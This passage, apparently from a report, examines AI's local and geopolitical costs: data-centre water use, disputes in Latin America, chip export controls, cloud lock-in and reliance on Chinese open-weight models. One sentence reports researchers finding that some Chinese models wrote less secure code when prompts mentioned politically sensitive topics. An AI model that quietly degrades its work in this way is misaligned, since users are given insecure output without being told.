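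The "closed-loop" cooling that companies often advertise recirculates the liquid around the chips, but the equipment outdoors may still evaporate water. Meta's new campus in Lebanon, Indiana, recirculates its server coolant, yet Meta has secured about 30 million litres a day from the local water system for the hottest days.

Data centres also use water indirectly, because the power stations that supply them evaporate it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes a data centre with no evaporative cooling, where all the water use happens at the power stations. Estimates of indirect use vary widely, partly because analysts count hydropower's water use differently. If they attribute all the evaporation from American reservoirs to electricity, hydropower uses 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. If they subtract what would have evaporated without the dams and divide the rest between hydropower and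 the reservoirs' other uses, the figure is about 4 litres. Masanet shows that differences in method can change an estimate for American data centres about 24-fold.

### From megawatts to litres

Engineers use two standard ratios to measure how efficiently a data centre uses electricity and water. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a perfect score is 1. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site for each kilowatt-hour that equipment uses. Han and colleagues collected 2024 figures for the American data centres of 12 companies. PUE ranged from 1.08 to 1.46, and WUE from 0.06 to 1.36.

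Take a data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and the ratios of the biggest electricity user among the 12, a PUE of 1.09 and a WUE of 1.13:

100 MW × 1.09 = 109 MW of electricity

100,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.13 litres ≈ 2.7 million litres a day

That figure covers only the water that evaporates. The company also drains some water to stop minerals building up, so the data centre takes in about 3.5 million litres a day. An average American home uses 522 litres a day indoors, so the data centre uses as much water as about 6,700 homes, or a town of about 17,000 people. The town returns most of its water as sewage, while the data centre returns less than a quarter. Another large company in the same table has a WUE of 0.10. At that rate, the data centre would need as much water as about 600 homes.

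Dry cooling would save nearly all of this water at the site. In Nevada, one company's mainly dry-cooled data centre has a PUE 6 to 10 per cent higher than its evaporative one. In the example, the same increase would add 7 to 11 megawatts, roughly the average use of 6,000 to 9,000 American homes. If the power stations evaporate 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating the extra electricity would use at most about half a million litres a day. Dry cooling therefore still saves water overall, but a town with a weak electricity grid may not want to use more electricity to save water.

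### Small nationally, large locally

Han and colleagues estimate that by 2030 data centres could account for 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of the water that American public systems withdraw. That share is modest, but utilities can't easily move water from wet regions to dry ones. They also have to build pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day of the year, when evaporative cooling needs the most water. A 100-megawatt data centre could need up to 9.5 million litres on such a day, and more in a hot climate. In Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water" when a developer asked for 23 million litres a day.

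*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) compares peak demand for cooling water at ten American data centres with what their utilities could deliver. Demand ranged from 0.2 to 134 per cent of that supply. Taking 14 million litres a day would use 0.05 per cent of the Missouri River's available flow in a drought, but 104 per cent of the flow in Arizona's Salt River. Electricity demand can also be concentrated. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024.

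Data centres need much less land than farms or mines. Google's site in Uruguay covers about 30 hectares. Land becomes a serious issue mainly where other people have a claim to it, as in the Brazilian case below.

### Disputes in Latin America

Google planned a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, and got environmental approval from Chile in February 2020. The company wanted to take 169 litres a second from the city's aquifer, or 14.6 million litres a day with continuous pumping. The municipality and a group of residents went to court. Google then proposed air cooling, and everyone but one woman dropped the case (Roa Núñez, 2026, *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*). In 2024 the court partly annulled the approval because the assessment had ignored the effect of climate change on the aquifer, and Google abandoned its original design.

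Google returned in 2026 with an air-cooled design, after the rules had changed. Data centres had needed an environmental assessment mainly because they store diesel for backup generators. A decree published in January 2026 raised the threshold for an assessment from 80 tonnes of fuel to 1,000. In October the authorities decided that the new project needed no assessment, according to BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026). OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that they reasoned that the project's 44 diesel engines are only for backup.

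Campaigners now object to noise, heat and the risk of diesel leaking into the aquifer (El Ciudadano, *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos*, 2026). They have also asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to question Chile about the decree, which they say the government tailored to data centres. The air-cooled design largely meets the court's concern about water, but without an assessment residents have no formal way to challenge the project's other effects. The decree matters beyond Cerrillos because Chile has 36 data centres in operation and another 34 planned (Belaich, *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*, 2026).

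Google's plans for a data centre near Montevideo, Uruguay, required 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. The public learned this figure in 2023 only because a researcher, Daniel Pena, took the environment ministry to court. Uruguay was then in its worst drought in seven decades, and Montevideo's tap water had turned salty. After protests, Google switched to air cooling and began building in 2024.

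The mapping group GeoComunes counted 17 existing or planned data centres above a single aquifer in the Mexican state of Querétaro, according to El Economista's *Querétaro concentra 17 centros de datos y proyectos sobre un acuífero* (2026). Farms, factories and towns hold rights to take 56.9 million cubic metres more water from this aquifer each year than is naturally replaced. A Microsoft subsidiary is allowed to pump 25,000 cubic metres a year from its well there, which is less than 0.05 per cent of this deficit. But three of the sites are larger than 100 megawatts. If each used as much groundwater as the data centre in the worked example, their combined use would equal about 7 per cent of the deficit.

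Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer to the truth, because Mexico publishes very little about the water use of individual data centres. The state government says a medium-sized one uses as much water as a 300-room hotel (Quadratin Querétaro, *Centro de datos mediano consume agua como hotel de 300 habitaciones*, 2026), and it plans to release measurements in 2027. People living nearby also report power cuts (Olvera, *Los centros de datos absorben el agua de Querétaro*, 2026). President Claudia Sheinbaum has welcomed the industry but warned against making Mexico a processing centre for the rest of the world without counting the water and electricity (Barber, *The Water Squeeze Behind Mexico's Tech Boom*, 2026).

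The Anacé, an Indigenous people in north-eastern Brazil, say that the site of TikTok's planned data centre in Caucaia is on their traditional land and that nobody consulted them. TikTok announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (nearly $40 billion). The state environmental agency had licensed the project after a simplified study instead of a full one. TikTok's parent company is Chinese, so complaints of this kind extend beyond American companies.

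### What the hosts receive

A large data centre employs many people during construction, but usually no more than a few hundred once it is running. Tax revenue could matter more than these jobs. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from them. Virginia gives data centres generous tax exemptions, but its counties can still tax the equipment inside them. Latin American governments have often given up such revenue. Google's Uruguayan site is in a free-trade zone, whose tenants have traditionally paid no corporate income tax, and TikTok's site is in an export zone that also offers tax breaks. In Querétaro, the charity Oxfam México objects that technology companies receive incentives while they put pressure on local water, power and land (Sociedad Noticias' *Oxfam alerta por agua, energía y tierras en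 Querétaro* (2026)).

Host countries also get some computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all opened cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing) in Querétaro in 2024 or early 2025, so a Mexican bank can store its data in Mexico. But a company can use a data centre in Mexico or Chile to serve customers anywhere. In September 2025, Brazil issued a temporary decree offering tax relief to data centres that kept their water usage effectiveness (WUE) at or below 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour and reserved at least 10 per cent of their capacity for the Brazilian market, which left up to 90 per cent to sell abroad.

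### The dual footprint

The French sociologist Paola Tubaro argues in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* that researchers should study such environmental harms together with harms to workers. By "dual footprint" she means AI's total impact on the natural and social surroundings that supply its resources. Her case studies, Argentina and Madagascar, both export minerals and data work. She thinks they export both because countries short of capital and foreign currency have reason to sell them cheaply. Buyers then pay less than the full cost, leaving people in the exporting country to bear the rest.

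In Argentina, many data workers are graduates who also have a main job. Platforms can pay them little and offer no protection because their main employers provide it. Madagascar's data workers serve mainly clients in France, the former colonial ruler. Three-quarters have degrees, yet many still live with their parents because of low pay, so in effect their families subsidise French technology companies. They have little chance of promotion because clients keep control of production or give middle-management jobs to contractors in North Africa.

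Tubaro connects this to dependency theory. She argues that countries could develop while dependent, as Cardoso thought possible, only if AI producers paid the full social cost of what they use. But the full cost is hard to determine. The parents of a graduate in Antananarivo would also support her if she had no job, so a French company that hires her may be reducing their burden. The argument is stronger where data work draws people away from jobs that would have paid them enough to live on. Tubaro also can't show how much of the damage from mining is due to AI, since most lithium goes to other uses. She presents the footprint as a way to map effects and doesn't claim to have measured them.

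### Where the burden falls

Tubaro finds that the carbon emissions and water use of data centres occur mainly in the countries that lead AI development, which is awkward for critics of AI colonialism. The United States has more data centres than any other country and hosts most of the computing behind frontier AI, so Americans bear much of the local burden. Six in ten of them support limits on new data centres, according to Periódico AM's *Alarma impacto de la IA en agua y energía en EU* (2026). China also bears the burden of its own industry, with 72 per cent of its data centre capacity in regions where water is scarce. One would expect a colonial power to send its most water-intensive work abroad, but neither country has done so on a large scale.

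Critics can reply that the same data centre does more harm where regulators are weak, and there is some evidence for this. In Louisiana a technology company has promised up to $400 million for local water systems, and a developer in Wisconsin is paying more than $100 million. Chile instead relaxed its assessment rules. In Rüsberg's interview *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*, a campaigner from Cerrillos describes a state that serves corporate interests and warns India against following the same path.

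Courts in Chile and Uruguay helped residents against Google, which changed its data centre designs in both countries. American regulation also has gaps, and as of 2025 no American state or city had a water permit specifically for data centres, according to Akinade and colleagues. The evidence shows that some poorer hosts get worse deals, but it is too limited to show that they generally get weaker protection than towns in Georgia or Arizona.

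Critics have a stronger case when they say that poorer host countries get less of the computing they power. An American town may get no more use from its data centre than Cerrillos would, but the United States also has the company's headquarters, most of its profits and legal authority over it, while Chile would have only the data centre. Building more data centres in poorer countries would give their governments more authority over the machines, but it would also use more of their electricity, water and land. A data centre in Nairobi like the one in the worked example would draw 4 to 5 per cent of Kenya's peak electricity demand.

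## Dependence on foreign chips and cloud services

A government that hosts a data centre can tax it, inspect it and cut off its electricity, but it has much less say over who owns the computers inside or whether more chips will arrive.

Most countries host very little AI compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The other 18 per cent is spread across the rest of the world, which has four-fifths of humanity. The United States therefore has roughly 75 times as much AI compute per person as countries other than itself and China.

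China's share is uncertain because the estimate relies on customs records, which omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The share located in the United States is nearly the same, but only by coincidence, since some of the five companies' chips are in Ireland or Malaysia and some of the chips in the United States belong to others, such as SpaceX.

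### Territory, ownership and chips

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The host government can enforce its laws on the data centres, the owner's home government can give the owner orders, and the chip designer's home government can stop the supply of new chips.

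The three researchers took a census of nine American, Chinese and European cloud companies, which have about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these companies had 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, offered AI chips. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had only chips for running finished ones. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. South Africa was the only African country with such a region, and Brazil the only South American one.

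Far fewer countries have companies that own AI cloud regions than host such regions. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, American companies ran 87 of the regions, and only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI regions at home owned by their own companies. Only the United States and China have domestic chip suppliers. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* puts American companies' share of AI chips at over 95 per cent.

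The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that the census records which types of chip each region offers but not how many. This makes compute look more evenly spread among countries than it is, since the United States has a fifth of the AI regions but, by Epoch AI's estimate, 72 per cent of the compute. The census also leaves out small local cloud companies, which makes some countries look more dependent than they are.

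The same team's earlier paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), also reported AI chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru as of October 2023. All three countries had only the V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017. The later census may have stopped counting a chip that old, in which case a country has to keep buying newer chips to be counted.

Brazil's strongest control over data centres comes from having them on its territory. Its courts can order a data centre in São Paulo to hand over records, and its government can limit water use, as it did in its 2025 decree. Brazil has little control through ownership, because none of the nine cloud companies is Brazilian. It has its own data-centre companies, such as Scala, but they mostly house other companies' machines. No Brazilian company designs AI chips, so American export rules can determine which chips the country's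 data centres contain.

### American export rules

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it began to require a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres are. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that officials reminded exporters in May 2026 that this requirement had never lapsed.

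In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a plan to license sales to the whole world. Under this "AI Diffusion Rule", countries fell into three tiers:

- Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy almost without limit.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically nothing.
- Every other country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips over three years, enough for one data centre of around 70 megawatts. Companies that the United States had approved could bring in more.

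The 18 allies included no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. But Poland, Switzerland and Israel were also in the middle tier, so the plan did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. Its stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. (Whether safety can justify such limits is a separate question.)

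A clause in a US export rule would have made the concentration of compute a legal requirement. To get general approval to build abroad, an American cloud company would have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the rule's middle tier. The chip industry and several US allies protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

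Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 American officials had not considered renting out computing power an export. A Chinese company could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closed this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company from China or another embargoed country. The threshold is low enough that about 760 H100s, which draw roughly a megawatt, would reach it.

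The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. They have some grounds for this fear, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for buyers with headquarters in the United States. Microsoft therefore only has to report the chips it ships to its own data centre in São Paulo, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for a licence. The exemption makes it harder for Brazil to move from hosting compute to owning it.

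TikTok's planned data centre in Caucaia, Brazil, may need a licence too for any advanced American chips it uses, since TikTok's parent company is based in Beijing. American officials could block the chips after Brazilian authorities have approved the project. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines half the world's tantalum, has long been on the same embargo list as China, so Congolese companies also face these restrictions.

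In less than two years, Brazilian buyers went from a planned national quota to no quota, and then to individual licences. The Brazilian government had no vote on these changes, though it can comment on the latest rule, as anyone can, until 19 January 2027.

### Legal orders, suspended services and rationing

American law also applies to American companies abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US court can order Microsoft to hand over a customer's data even if it is stored in Nairobi, and Chinese companies face similar requirements under Chinese law. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would not be passed to US authorities.

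Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimate how far this legal reach extends. They collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment. Chinese companies accounted for 5 per cent. The authors then took an existing estimate that 54 per cent of the world's compute is in the United States, and added the American-operated share of the rest:

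0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

By this estimate, the US government may have a legal claim on about three-quarters of the world's compute. The 54 per cent figure covers large data centres of every kind. An estimate for AI compute alone can use Epoch AI's figure of 72 per cent for the United States and the paper's figure of 56 per cent for American operators' share of investment in AI projects elsewhere. Applying the 56 per cent to the 18 per cent of AI compute outside the United States and China gives a total of 0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56), or about 82 per cent.

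These figures are rough, because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment, and China publishes little about its data centres. A legal claim also does not amount to control, because the host government can forbid what an American court orders, and the company then has to break one country's law or the other's.

A provider can suspend a service much faster than a customer can get a court order to restore it. On 22 July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries, from its email and other office software. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara four days earlier because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. Nayara said that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It sued in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to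 an Indian provider, and Microsoft restored the service about a week after the suspension. The dispute did not involve AI, but a company that rents AI chips from Microsoft could lose access to them in the same way.

The November 2026 rule makes this kind of threat explicit. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". A data centre in Thailand that misses the deadline could lose access to new chips for all its customers, including Thai ones.

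Since January 2026, the United States has reviewed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule in the Federal Register gives American customers priority and limits shipments to China to half the number sold in the United States. President Trump had already said that the government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds from these sales.

Poorer countries more often wait for chips for commercial reasons than because of export controls. In the October 2023 census, the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, was available in eight cloud regions in the United States and one elsewhere, in the Netherlands. Export controls explain why China had none, but no rule barred Amazon from installing H100s in Cape Town. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that companies install new chips first where most of their customers already are, which attracts more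 customers there.

### Cheap rent and competing suppliers

Critics describe this arrangement as domination, but many customers rent foreign compute simply because it costs less. Suppose that an AI chip, with its share of the server and network, costs $30,000 and lasts four years, and that a cloud company rents out the same chip for $3 an hour. Owning it costs $7,500 a year before electricity and staff:

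$7,500 ÷ $3 = 2,500 hours

A university in Nairobi that needs the chip for fewer than 2,500 hours a year (29 per cent of the time) saves money by renting. The cloud company can charge so little because other customers use the chip the rest of the time.

However, renting leaves the customer more exposed to a cut-off. If the United States stopped selling chips to Kenya, the university's own chips would keep working for years, whereas a cloud company can close an account the same day. Owning chips costs more, so a country has to judge whether a cut-off is likely enough to justify the extra cost.

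Competition protects customers from high prices better than it protects them from governments. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with one another, but all three must obey American law. A customer who wants to avoid American law needs a Chinese or local supplier, but Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Chinese clouds would not help much if the problem were the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese customers want most of that.

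Rich countries also depend on foreign suppliers. Britain's intelligence agencies reportedly store secrets on Amazon's cloud, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*. The United States relies on Taiwan to manufacture Nvidia's chips. Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026) reports that demand for AI hardware has made Taiwan a bigger supplier of goods to the United States than mainland China. Taiwan does not dominate the United States as a result, so relying on a foreign supplier is not enough for domination.

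### Exit and retaliation

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives one country power over another when the other would find it much harder to do without that trade. For chips and cloud services, this power depends on how easily a country could leave its supplier (exit) and how much it could hurt the supplier's country in return (retaliation). Either option gives a country some protection, but a country with neither depends on its supplier's goodwill.

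| Country | Relies on | Exit | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip factories in Taiwan | Slow: new factories take years to build | Strong: Taiwan needs American weapons and customers |
| China | Foreign chips, memory and chip-making machines | Partial, at a large cost in computing power | Strong: rare earths and gallium |
| Netherlands | American chips and clouds | Possible for some cloud services, not for chips | Strong: ASML's machines, though using them would hurt its allies |
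| Brazil | American chips, mostly foreign clouds | Can change clouds, not chips | Some: a 2025 law lets it suspend trade concessions and patent rights |
| Kenya | American chips, mostly foreign clouds | Can change clouds, not chips | Very little |

China shows how much retaliation matters. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States, so it would lose more from a complete break. When the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, official Nvidia exports to China paused. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei then became China's leading source of AI compute, so China had a partial alternative. China also retaliated in October 2025 by announcing sweeping controls on rare earths. The following month, each side suspended some of its restrictions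 for a year, and the United States had to suspend a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

Singapore is richer per person than the United States and had five cloud regions with AI chips in 2023, more than any country except China and the United States. It responded to the November 2026 licence requirement by reviewing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Its wealth and the cloud regions on its territory had not given it anything like China's bargaining power. On this test, the United States and China are interdependent, though unequally, while Kenya is dependent. Brazil's position is closer to Kenya's than to China's.

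The record mostly supports the defence that the United States has aimed its chip export rules at China and has shown little interest in governing Brazil or Kenya through them. The rules have still affected other countries' laws. After American complaints about smuggling, Malaysia began in July 2025 to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips. Sixteen months later the United States put Malaysia on its licence list anyway. This pressure arguably resembles what Kwame Nkrumah called neocolonialism, although Malaysia also has its own reasons to stop smugglers.

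Another reply, which does not need evidence of bad intentions, draws on Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers. They hold that a person is dominated if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. By this standard, a country that can neither leave nor retaliate is dominated even if American officials approve every licence. But domination requires arbitrary power, and a published rule with a licensing procedure and courts to enforce it is less arbitrary than a master's whim. The weak point in this defence is that the procedure is accountable to American voters and companies, while Brazilians can only submit comments.

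Governments don't need to build a whole chip industry to make it easier to leave a foreign supplier. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries outside the two great powers pool a modest amount of compute, enough to keep essential services running if a foreign supplier withdrew. The pool would still consist largely of American chips, so it would give countries time more than independence. Governments would also have to own and run it themselves. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the "sovereign" services American companies sell often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it.

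## Dependence on foreign models and attempts to build alternatives

A government that owns chips still needs a model, and most of the best models are available only as paid services. These services are easy to start using but become harder to leave as the customer builds more on top of them, a problem economists call lock-in.

### How lock-in builds up

Suppose a bank in Nairobi uses an American model to answer its customers and wants to switch to another company's model. Its programmers have written instructions that suit the current model, connected it to the bank's account system and tested it on thousands of questions. They would have to repeat most of this work, because the new model would respond differently to the same instructions, and staff would have to learn new tools. The current provider may also hold the bank's records of past conversations. If the bank has paid to fine-tune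 the model, which means training it further on the bank's own examples, it usually can't take the fine-tuned model to another provider.

The cost of leaving limits how much a supplier can charge. If the bank pays $10,000 a month, and switching would take two programmers six months at $3,000 a month each, leaving costs $36,000. Spread over three more years of use, that is:

$36,000 ÷ 36 months = $1,000 a month

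The supplier could raise its price by almost 10 per cent before the bank gained anything by moving to a rival at the old price. The six-month switching time is a realistic upper figure. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the American delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it might need that long to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. DoorDash also said it could drop most of its other Chinese models almost immediately, so lock-in varies widely within a single company.

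A supplier can also force customers to switch models. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025 and withdrew it in July. Suppliers can raise prices too, as Google did in June 2025 when it doubled the price of text input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the price of any given level of ability has fallen steeply every year, so customers have more reason to worry about losing a model than about overpaying for it.

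### Four ways out

| Way out | Rough cost | Control gained | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from several suppliers | Extra testing and programming for each one | Can leave any one supplier | The suppliers as a group, and the laws they obey |
| Run an open-weight model locally | From about $30,000 to $720,000 for a minimal set of chips | Nobody can withdraw the copy or change its price | Chips, and the developer's next release |
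| Adapt an open-weight model | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars, plus data | The same, and a better fit with local needs | Chips, and someone else's base model |
| Train a national model | Tens of millions of dollars, or billions to compete near the frontier | Training data, design and timing | Chips, and often foreign clouds and investors |

The cheapest way to reduce dependence on a foreign supplier is to buy from several. Malaysia does this with infrastructure, hosting both Amazon's and Alibaba's data centres. Huynh (2026) argues in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that this gives Malaysia an alternative if the United States or China threatens to cut it off, but exposes data there to both countries' laws. This approach also works only if customers keep their software ready to move, and few will pay for a second supplier they hardly use.

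Running a model locally protects the customer better. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte each they fill 2,800 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory:

2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20 chips

The chips must also hold the text they are processing, so a realistic minimum is three servers with eight chips each. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier for a university in Nairobi, that comes to $720,000 before electricity and staff. A busy national service would need many more servers. Much smaller models can run on a single chip, and one may be good enough to sort a ministry's letters.

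Adapting an open model costs little because someone else has already paid for most of the training. Nigeria's government worked with a local company, Awarri, on N-ATLAS, which Stanford HAI describes as the country's first open-source multilingual model for African languages. It is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta released in 2024. Latam-GPT, which a Chilean research centre launched with partners across Latin America in February 2026, also builds on Llama and reportedly cost about $550,000. Neither programme could have trained a comparable model from scratch on that kind of budget.

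Kimi K3.1 Pro has 350 times as many parameters as N-ATLAS. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but Nigerians who want help with difficult programming will still turn to a foreign model. The data that Awarri collected is more durable than the model itself. Singapore's SEA-LION project, which serves Southeast Asian languages, has built versions on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. It could change suppliers because it kept its own training data.

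### Sarvam and the national model

India has gone further and paid for its own models. Sarvam, the company the government chose to build the country's first domestic foundation model, launched a model with 105 billion parameters in 2026 and plans another with a trillion. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports a speech by Sarvam's co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, who said that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence", as it had once exported cotton and imported cloth. He did not think India should be proud of being the largest user of ChatGPT.

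The government lent Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. At the $3 an hour used earlier for rented chips, that much computing would cost:

4,096 × 4,380 hours × $3 ≈ $54 million

India can easily afford this. But Raghavan sells the alternative to foreign models, and it reduces dependence only if Indians use it. They can choose ChatGPT or a free Chinese model instead, and if the government forced them to use a weaker one, they would bear the burden of the country's independence. Raghavan's company, Sarvam, seems to accept this. On the day of the report, it announced Token Factory, a service that runs on chips in India and offers Sarvam's models and foreign ones through the same connection.

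Such a programme still has value as insurance, because India now has engineers who have trained a large model from scratch and could do it again if foreign suppliers left. They would need American chips, though, and CSET, a Georgetown think tank, calls this kind of arrangement "partial sovereignty".

### Chinese open-weight models

Countries that want to run or adapt an open model will often choose a Chinese one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), two US House committees reported in November 2026 that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese models. Amazon has since released a stronger open-weight model, Ergo.

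Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. He takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and looks back to the first day that a closed model on public sale had reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier by this measure and Ergo was 177 days behind. Other estimates are longer:

- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the figure in its title, from a report by Mozilla.
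- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at computer security, where the best open model came from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).
- CAISI, a testing centre in the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

These estimates cover different models, tests and dates, so they don't show whether the gap is closing. The best private models may also be further ahead than estimated. A lag of a few months matters little to most customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that the leading Chinese models can now do much of the programming work on which Anthropic built its business.

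Some American companies use Chinese models in their products and operations. Airbnb told the House committees that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an outside developer recognised it. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the main public repository over a year, but downloads are a poor measure of use because a single copy may serve millions of people or never run at all.

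The two committee chairmen compare American companies' use of Chinese AI with the spread of cheap Huawei network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. "What begins as cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on", they write in the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Critics of AI colonialism make a similar complaint on behalf of Kenya or Brazil. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who call the inquiry politically driven and predict higher costs for American companies.

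The committees' own evidence makes the comparison with Huawei look weak. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid no Chinese developer and have no contract with one, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The Chinese government therefore can't switch the models off, raise their price or easily read what customers type. The models could still contain hidden flaws, and some researchers found that certain Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. But a company that finds such a flaw can usually replace the model faster than a telephone company can replace its masts.

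Chinese developers have more power over the next model. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for almost two weeks before it released the weights on 4 November, a date it had chosen itself, as Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported at the launch. The House chairmen add that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Suppose it stopped all further releases now. A year later, a country that still relied on its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be:

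93 + 365 = 458 days behind

That is about 15 months. The country would have fallen well behind, but by Raschka's index it would still have a model as good as any on public sale at the start of September 2026.

China's position also depends on the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on another model's answers) among the sources of Chinese ability. If American officials stopped both, free Chinese models would probably improve more slowly for everyone who uses them.

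Open weights end one kind of dependence, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but users still depend on others for the next advance. Nkrumah worried that client states would merely change masters, but a supplier that can't withdraw its model has much less power over the countries using it. A country loses that protection if it buys a complete package. CSET reports that Zhipu markets "sovereign" systems to foreign governments, combining Chinese models with hardware on the customer's premises, and lists Kenya among the countries that could host them. A Kenyan ministry that bought one would need Zhipu for repairs and updates.

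### Europe's dependence

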